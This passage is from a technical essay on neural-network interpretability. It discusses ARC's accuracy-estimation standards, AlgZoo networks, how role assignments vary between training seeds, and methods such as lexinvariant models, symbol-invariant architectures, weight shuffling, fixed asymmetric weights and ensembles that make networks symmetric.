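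In ARC's view, explaining a network means producing a *mechanistic estimate* of its loss or a related quantity, such as its accuracy. This estimate is deduced from the network's structure rather than from its performance on sample inputs. The method receives the weights of each new network, so it can compute role assignments, such as which letter has a detector, even when they differ from seed to seed.

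ARC compares a method with random sampling that uses the same amount of computation. For a network with an accuracy of 95.3%, a sample of 1,000 inputs has a typical error of

√(0.953 × 0.047 / 1,000) ≈ 0.007,

or 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic estimate that takes as much computation as those 1,000 runs should be at least as accurate.

A good estimate for one network could be luck. A method that always answered 95.3% would be exactly right for this network but wrong for most others. ARC therefore wants a method to match sampling on average over seeds.

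A test that takes less compute than retraining is to add noise to the weights of one network and average the errors over the noisy copies. ARC considers this test worse than retraining, and arbitrary role assignments are one reason it might be. The noisy copies will mostly keep the original assignment, so a method that had the b detector built in could pass this test and fail on a network trained from another seed.

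### The second-largest of ten numbers

The largest AlgZoo network that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. Its main unsolved example has 432. This network reads ten numbers, one at a time, and outputs the position of the second-largest. It has 16 hidden neurons, whose values h change with each new number x:

h_new = ReLU(W_hh h_old + W_hi x).

After the last number, a third matrix, W_oh, turns h into ten logits. The three matrices have 256, 16 and 160 entries. The network is right 95.3% of the time on numbers drawn from a standard normal distribution.

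The task is symmetric because moving the numbers to other positions moves the answer with them. But the network reads the positions in order, so there may be good reasons for it to treat them unequally, as there are for a transformer with a causal mask.

By hand, ARC found a group of neurons with few connections to the rest. After some rescaling, neurons 2 and 4 approximately follow these rules, with the old values on the right:

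n₂ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄) and n₄ = ReLU(x − n₂ − n₄).

Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the newest one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the newest exceeds it. Their sum is the largest number so far, or zero if all the numbers are negative. Three more neurons use these values:

n₆ = ReLU(n₂ − x),
n₇ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ − x),
n₁ = ReLU(n₂ + n₄ + n₆ − n₇ − x).

If the sequence begins with 1, 4 and 3, the idealized rules give:

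| Newest number | n₂ | n₄ | n₆ | n₇ | n₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the last row, neuron 7 holds the maximum of all three numbers, with the newest subtracted, which is 4 − 3 = 1. Neuron 6 does the same but leaves out the 4, the number before the newest, so its value is 3 − 3 = 0. Neuron 1 leaves out the 1, two places before the newest, so its value is 4 − 3 = 1.

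ARC calls these quantities *leave-one-out maxima*. They help find the second-largest number because leaving out a number changes the maximum only if that number is the largest, in which case the second-largest becomes the maximum.

ARC used the idea to design a network with 22 hidden neurons that computes all ten leave-one-out maxima and is right 99% of the time. The trained network cannot be a copy of this design because it has only 16 neurons, and ARC could not match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the design. Eleven of the 16 remain largely unexplained, and most of those have denser connections. The rules for the other five are approximate, and the errors matter more for the more complicated neurons.

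ARC considers the explanation incomplete because it does not yield an adequate estimate of the network's accuracy. For most of the larger AlgZoo networks, including this one, ARC would consider it a major breakthrough for an estimate to match random sampling. ARC's standard allows for arbitrary assignments, but no method in *AlgZoo* meets that standard for a network of this size.

### Measuring an explanation in bits

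ARC's second, stricter standard is called *surprise accounting*. An outcome with probability p has a surprise of log₂(1/p) bits, so correctly guessing a coin toss has a surprise of one bit. The total surprise of an explanation is the surprise of the facts it establishes about the weights plus the surprise of the network's accuracy given those facts. ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no larger than the number of bits of optimization that training used to select the network.

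ARC's worked example is a network with ten parameters that finds the smaller of two numbers and makes about one error in 13,000 cases. The explanation uses the signs of the ten parameters and whether four of them are larger or smaller than 1 in absolute value, which takes 14 bits. Four comparisons between coefficients add 4 bits. Two pairs of coefficients must also be equal to within one part in 2,048, which adds 11 bits per pair. The explanation therefore takes about 40 bits in total and leaves almost no surprise about the network's accuracy. ARC considers it plausible that training used about as many bits of optimization.

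Checking every case separately, as in this example, becomes impractical in deeper networks because the number of cases grows exponentially with depth. For the network with 32 parameters, ARC used approximate symmetries in the weights to reduce the number of checks.

Bits can also measure how much of an explanation depends on the seed. The following application to the counting network is only an illustration, not a result of ARC's. If the four layer 0 heads do equivalent work, there are 151,200 role assignments, so naming one takes

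log₂ 151,200 ≈ 17.2 bits.

About 12.6 of these bits specify how the letters are divided into groups, and the other 4.6 specify how the four anchors are paired with the letters of the last group.

The rest of the explanation describes the division and how each group contributes to the count. Suppose this takes 500 bits, an invented figure. Explaining ten networks from scratch would then take 10 × 517.2 = 5,172 bits. If the division recurs in all ten, the 500 bits are needed only once, and the total falls to 500 + 10 × 17.2 = 672 bits.

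A full accounting would require more, because each network's weights also have to be checked separately. For example, the detector has to ignore every letter but one, and its output has to change by the equivalent of one count. These facts are less surprising if earlier networks had the same division, but someone still has to verify them.

Averaging discards the choice of assignment, while this accounting includes the 17.2 bits needed to specify it. Those bits are worth including in a claim about a particular network because they identify which letters a failing head would affect.

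### When the division changes

If the division itself changes between seeds, relabelling can no longer make Enouen's account fit, so the account no longer saves work. Nobody knows how often this happens in the counting network, but the networks that combine permutations and those that sort lists both differed between seeds in ways that relabelling could not undo.

Even if another network divides the work among its heads differently, head 0 still detects b in the network that Enouen examined, and this is enough for someone auditing that network.

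A more general pattern may also hold in other networks. "Each layer 1 head adds one to the count for every letter in its group" could be true whatever the sizes of the groups. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* offers some support for looking for such patterns, since the algorithms tended to recur in models of different sizes. But a more general claim predicts less. This one would not predict how many letters a failing head affects, and an extremely general claim might fit almost any network that works. The claim that all modular addition networks follow one algorithm has this weakness.

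If only a few divisions occur, researchers could explain each one once. Ten letters can be divided among up to four heads in 23 combinations of group sizes, ignoring the order of the heads. If all 23 were equally likely, identifying the right one would take another 4.5 bits. Most of the effort would go into the explanations, since each division may need its own, and networks with the same group sizes can still use different mechanisms. A catalogue would be worthwhile if two or three divisions covered most seeds. Only a training claim based on many networks could establish that they do.

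ARC's approach would analyse each network afresh, so it does not need the division to recur. It is the most complete answer in principle, but it depends on a method that works reliably across seeds. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* instead proposes constraining the Rashomon set, the set of equally good networks, during training so that these networks can differ less internally.

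## Ways to remove the arbitrary assignment

Instead of explaining arbitrary assignments, researchers can try to train networks that lack them or make every training run arrive at the same one. For randomization to help, it has to change the vectors that represent the letters. Renaming the letters at random in every training string would change nothing in the counting task. The data are already symmetric, so the renamed strings would have the same distribution as the originals, and the network could still give b its own detector.

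### New vectors for every sequence

Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023), in *Lexinvariant Language Models*, trained language models without a fixed token embedding. For every training sequence, they drew a new random vector for each token and used it for all occurrences of that token in the sequence. They also used these vectors to compute the logits.

With this method, the counting network could not have a detector for b, because no single direction would represent b across strings. It could still test whether two letters are the same, which is all that relation-based counting needs.

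A language model is *lexinvariant* if renaming the tokens never changes the probability of a sequence. Such a model gives "a big banana" and "e cop cekeke" the same probability. Assigning random vectors to tokens guarantees this only on average over the draws, so the model can still favour some tokens in a single draw.

The model has to infer what each symbol means from context, as if solving a cipher. Huang and colleagues measured its perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token. After 511 characters, it was 3.38, compared with 2.00 for an ordinary model. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the gap closed far more slowly because few tokens recur in such a short text. When the researchers enciphered English text, a small probe on the model's hidden vectors recovered the key with an average precision of 99.6% by the end of a sequence.

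The model was also about four times as accurate as an ordinary one on artificial tasks with random symbols, such as looking up a symbol in a table in the prompt. But Huang and colleagues consider the model unsuitable for practical use, because the context would have to supply every word and fact it needs.

### Algebra with symbols that change their meaning

A milder method keeps the embedding table but changes what the tokens stand for. *In-Context Algebra* (Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), from the research group behind the counting puzzle, gives transformers sequences of up to 200 facts of the form "xy = z" about small groups, such as addition modulo 7 or the rotations and reflections of a square. For each sequence, a program randomly assigns the group elements to some of 16 tokens, so the token g might be zero in one sequence and a quarter turn in the next.

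This makes the 16 tokens interchangeable but does not force the network to treat them alike. It could still handle g and h with different heads, but it can no longer give each token a fixed place on a circle, as networks do in ordinary modular addition.

The main network has four layers of eight heads. It reached nearly perfect accuracy, even on groups of eight elements that it had not seen in training. Todd and colleagues identified several mechanisms:

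- **Copying.** If the same fact occurred earlier, head 6 of the last layer attends to its answer and raises that token's logit. If only "yx = z" occurred, the head copies z for "xy =", which can be wrong in groups where the order matters.
- **Identity recognition.** The fact "dc = c" shows that d is the identity, the element that changes nothing, so "dp =" must have the answer p. Head 1 of the last layer raises the logits of both d and p, and head 6 lowers that of d.
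- **Cancellation.** Suppose that the question is "km =" and the context contains "kk = m" and "kt = k". The possible answers are the tokens linked to k or m, namely k, m and t. Two different products that start with k cannot have the same answer, which rules out m and k and leaves t.

The researchers tested the copying head by inserting its output from a sequence where copying was possible into one where it was not. The probability of the copied answer rose by 0.91 on average, and no other head had an effect above 0.08. A single head therefore seems to copy all 16 tokens, without the vocabulary being split among heads. The hidden vectors also separate facts that involve the identity from other facts, regardless of which tokens the facts contain.

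The list of mechanisms is incomplete. On questions that copying cannot answer, identity recognition could solve 28.7%, cancellation another 39.1%, and associativity, which chains several facts together, a further 16.9%. Together they could solve 84.7%, close to the network's accuracy of 87.3%. However, the network solved only about 60% of problems designed to require associativity, so it must answer some of the remaining questions in another way.

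Networks trained from different seeds went through the same stages in the same order. They learned to copy, then to cancel, and learned associativity last. This method removed the arbitrary choice of frequencies, but only because the networks no longer used frequencies.

### A separate stream for each symbol

Architecture can guarantee symmetry exactly. The transformer in *Names Don't Matter* processes the input once for each interchangeable token, in parallel streams with the same weights. Each stream has one vector for its own token and another for all the other interchangeable tokens. For "abac", the streams start as follows:

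| Stream | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | own | other | own | other |
| b | other | own | other | other |
| c | other | other | other | own |

A single stream cannot distinguish two "other" letters, so the streams have to share information. At each position, the network averages the hidden vectors of all streams, unless the position holds an interchangeable token, in which case it uses the vector from that token's own stream. Every stream can attend to the resulting vectors. The output logit of an interchangeable token comes from its own stream, while the logits of the remaining tokens are averaged over the streams.

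Swapping the names a and b only swaps two streams. The streams share the same weights and an average does not depend on order, so the output changes exactly as it should. In a counting network of this kind, the detectors for b and g would be the same weights applied in different streams.

The paper measures symmetry by renaming the variables in each input in n ways, undoing the renaming in the answers, and counting the distinct answers, u. The score, called *alpha-covariance*, is 1 − (u − 1)/(n − 1). For the task of finding values that make a logical formula true, the researchers trained models on two altered datasets. In the first, the variables always first appeared in the same order in the answer. The second had 80,000 examples instead of 800,000.

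| Training data | Network | Correct answers | Alpha-covariance, five variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed order | Ordinary | 41.6% | 10.7% |
| Fixed order | Ordinary, with random renaming | 93.9% | 93.2% |
| Fixed order | Symbol-invariant | 98.0% | 100% |
| Fewer examples | Ordinary | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Fewer examples | Ordinary, with random renaming | 57.5% | 95.1% |
| Fewer examples | Symbol-invariant | 70.4% | 100% |

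Random renaming helped greatly with the fixed-order data because those data were not already symmetric, but it still left some dependence on names. The earlier random embeddings of Işık and colleagues had the same problem, since different random draws could lead to different answers.

The computation needed for attention grows in proportion to the number of streams. With ten streams, the average time per example rose from 3.38 to 5.13 milliseconds, but a program with hundreds of variables would need too much computation. The network also cannot introduce a new variable, because its streams come from the symbols in the input.

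### Shuffling coordinates inside every layer

Lutz, Haris and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry Reveals Layerwise Dynamics*, enforced symmetry to make a network readable. Their transformers had to classify a point using 64 labelled examples in the prompt. Each point has seven features and belongs to one of three classes. Every prompt uses new random class boundaries, so the features are interchangeable, and so are the classes.

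The residual stream has one coordinate per feature and one per class. Before each attention layer, the researchers shuffle the feature coordinates among themselves and the class coordinates among themselves, then undo the shuffle afterwards:

Z_new = Z + Attn(ZP)Pᵀ.

Z contains the vectors of all the points, and P is a new permutation matrix drawn for every layer and every run of the network. A fixed shuffle would have no effect, because the layer's weights could adapt to it. With a new shuffle each time, the weights cannot learn to use coordinate 4 for a special purpose.

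In an ordinary network, the 10 × 10 matrix that combines the query and key weights has little visible structure. After training with shuffles, two numbers were enough to approximate its 100 entries, one for the features and one for the classes. The same was true of the combined value and output weights. Each layer then follows a short rule. If X holds the features of the examples and Y their labels, centred so that each label vector sums to zero, then

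A = softmax(αXXᵀ + γYYᵀ),
X_new = X + α′AX,
Y_new = Y + γ′AY.

The matrix A gives more weight to pairs of examples with similar features or the same label. Each example then adds a weighted average of the others to its own features and label, which pulls the classes apart. The test point follows the same rule but starts with an empty label, so it first attends to examples with similar features. It takes on some of their labels, which then affect its attention in later layers.

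To get such a clean result, Lutz and colleagues used one head per layer and left out feed-forward layers and normalization. The method also needs a coordinate for each interchangeable input, which the counting network lacks because its learned embeddings can spread a letter over all 32 dimensions.

### Unequal parts that fix the roles

The opposite approach is to make the network less symmetric, so that every run prefers the same assignment. Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, analysed layers with the weights

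W_eff = F + D ⊙ W,

where ⊙ multiplies matrices entry by entry. Only W is trained. F and D are fixed and the same in every run. Lim and colleagues had already proposed networks of this type, in which D switches off some of the trainable weights and F replaces them with constants.

Bürgin and colleagues define the *realization cost* of a function for a neuron as the smallest norm of trainable weights with which the neuron can compute it. Training tends to lead to small weights, especially with weight decay, so the network should learn an assignment with a low realization cost rather than one with a high realization cost.

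Suppose that a layer needs one neuron with weights (4, 0), which detects input a, and one with weights (0, 4), which detects b. Let every entry of D be 1, and let the fixed weights be (3, 0) for neuron 1 and (0, 3) for neuron 2. If neuron 1 detects a and neuron 2 detects b, the trainable weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a total squared norm of 2. If neuron 1 detects b and neuron 2 detects a, the trainable weights are (−3, 4) and (4, −3), with a total squared norm of 50. In an ordinary layer, where the fixed weights are zero, the total is 32 for both assignments.

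Unequal fixed weights matter only in directions in which the data vary. If a and b always had the same value, only the sum of a neuron's two fixed weights would affect its output. Each neuron's fixed weights add up to 3, so swapping the neurons would again leave the network's output unchanged.

To test this, the researchers trained pairs of networks with 64 neurons and averaged their weights without matching the neurons first. Averaging should work well only if each neuron has a similar role in both networks. On data that varied in 2, 8 and 32 dimensions, it reduced accuracy by 46.4, 15.7 and 6.1 percentage points. Each setting had only two pairs, but the trend agrees with the theory. For m neurons and k dimensions, the smallest gap between the neurons' fixed weights contains a factor of m^(−2/k). With 64 neurons, this factor is 0.016 for two dimensions and 0.77 for 32, so in two dimensions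 some neurons are almost interchangeable.

Switching off some weights without adding large constants removed the exact symmetry between neurons, but averaging still worked poorly in image classifiers. Adding large constants also has a drawback, because it keeps the trained network close to its random fixed weights. Bürgin and colleagues prove that such a network cannot compute some functions.

This method removes the variation between runs but keeps the asymmetry. In the example, neuron 1 detects a because someone chose (3, 0) as its fixed weights, and a different choice would have made it detect b. With this method, a claim such as "neuron 1 detects a" could hold for every seed with the same F and D. However, the experiments measured whether neurons matched between runs and did not measure which of several interchangeable inputs filled which role.

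### Averaging the outputs of many networks

Averaging outputs over all seeds gives a symmetric result even if no single network is symmetric. By the relabelling argument, a trained network θ and its relabelled version T_πθ are equally likely, and T_πθ treats πx as θ treats x. In an invariant task, therefore,

average of F(πx; θ) = average of F(πx; T_πθ) = average of F(x; θ).

The three-symbol network has three versions, each of which gives one symbol (a, b or c) its own hidden unit and makes the other two share one. On the artificial input (0, 1, −1), the versions for a, b and c output 0, 1 and 1. On the rearranged input (1, −1, 0), they output 1, 1 and 0. Each version's output changes under some rearrangement, but the average of the three is 2/3 on both of these inputs.

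Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, proved that the average prediction of an ensemble of infinitely wide networks is symmetric if the training data include every transformed version of each example. This holds at every stage of training and on all inputs, including ones unlike the training data. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extends the proof to networks of finite width and to training on small random batches. The extended proof requires symmetric starting weights and an architecture that does not favour some transformations over others.

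Averaging the predictions of M networks leaves an error proportional to 1/√M. Gerken and Kessel trained networks to predict the energy of a 5 × 5 grid of magnetic spins, which stays the same when the grid is rotated by 90 degrees. On unusual inputs, the predictions of single networks varied between rotations by 82% of a typical energy. For the averages of large ensembles, the figure was about 0.8%. Their largest ensembles had 10,000 members, so the expected figure is 82%/√10,000 = 0.82%.

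They also give a sufficient number of members for very wide networks. If the networks' outputs have variance Σ, the average of M of them is within δ of the true mean with probability 1 − ε when

M > −(2Σ/δ²) ln(√π ε).

A set of 485 networks is enough to keep the error within a tenth of a standard deviation with 95% probability. Halving the error takes four times as many networks. *Equivariance and Augmentation for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) derives a related bound on the symmetry error for finite numbers of sampled networks and test inputs.

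Smaller ensembles can be good enough for classification, where only the top answer counts. Gerken and Kessel trained image classifiers on pictures of clothing in 16 orientations and tested them on handwritten digits. On average, a single network gave the same answer as for the unrotated picture in 12.8 of the 16 orientations, and an ensemble of 100 did so in 15.2. A network with built-in rotation symmetry averaged 15.1, less than the full 16 because rotating pixels by such small angles introduces slight errors.

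An average of networks over all role assignments even has a symmetric mechanism, in a sense, because swapping a and c in the three-symbol example only reorders the six hidden units of the three networks. But an ensemble covering every role assignment of the counting network would need at least 151,200 members, and anyone explaining it would still face an arbitrary assignment in each one.

### From a symmetric network to an ordinary one

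Training a network to be symmetric produces a different network than ordinary training would. This matters to an auditor, who has to explain the network already in use. It matters little to a researcher who wants to know how a transformer could solve the task, and it doesn't matter to a developer who can deploy the symmetric network and explain that one.

In the algebra experiments, networks use circles and frequencies when the numbers are fixed, but copy and cancel when the symbols change. An explanation of one kind of network would clearly be wrong for the other. The two tasks differ, though, so the comparison does not directly test how symmetry affects a mechanism.

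Lutz and colleagues give the best evidence that an explanation of shuffled networks can also apply to ordinary ones. They compared the two kinds on the same prompts. Averaged over five training runs, the two kinds' probabilities for the correct class agreed with an R² above 0.98. The networks also responded similarly to small changes in the test point (correlation above 0.95) and relied on similar examples (correlation about 0.8). The short update rule reproduced the ordinary network's outputs with an R² of about 0.9.

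Lutz and colleagues conclude that shuffling changes the weights but preserves the algorithm. The evidence does not fully support this, because all of these measures depend only on how outputs respond to inputs. Two networks that compute the same function would match perfectly on them, even if they worked differently inside. Lutz and colleagues also found that an ordinary network resembled a shuffled one about as closely as it resembled another ordinary one, but this comparison would miss internal differences between seeds that don't affect the outputs, such as arbitrary role assignments.

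According to the theory in *Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels* (2024), the average of infinitely wide ordinary networks trained on transformed data converges to the average of networks with built-in symmetry. This result does not describe the mechanism of any individual network.

Comparing outputs can still rule out a link between a symmetric network and an ordinary one. *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries* (2026) defines a measure of the non-symmetric part of a network's output. Adding a symmetric function to the output does not change this measure. No symmetric network can reproduce the non-symmetric part, so its size sets a minimum for how much the two networks' outputs differ. If it is large, an explanation of the symmetric network cannot fully account for the ordinary one.

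Interventions inside the ordinary network would give stronger evidence for a link. In the classification task, the update rule predicts how the features and labels change at every layer. Researchers could match the ordinary network's coordinates, look for these values in it, replace them with those from another prompt, and check whether the answer changes as the rule predicts. In the counting task, Enouen's ablations already rule out the symmetric design as an explanation of the trained network.
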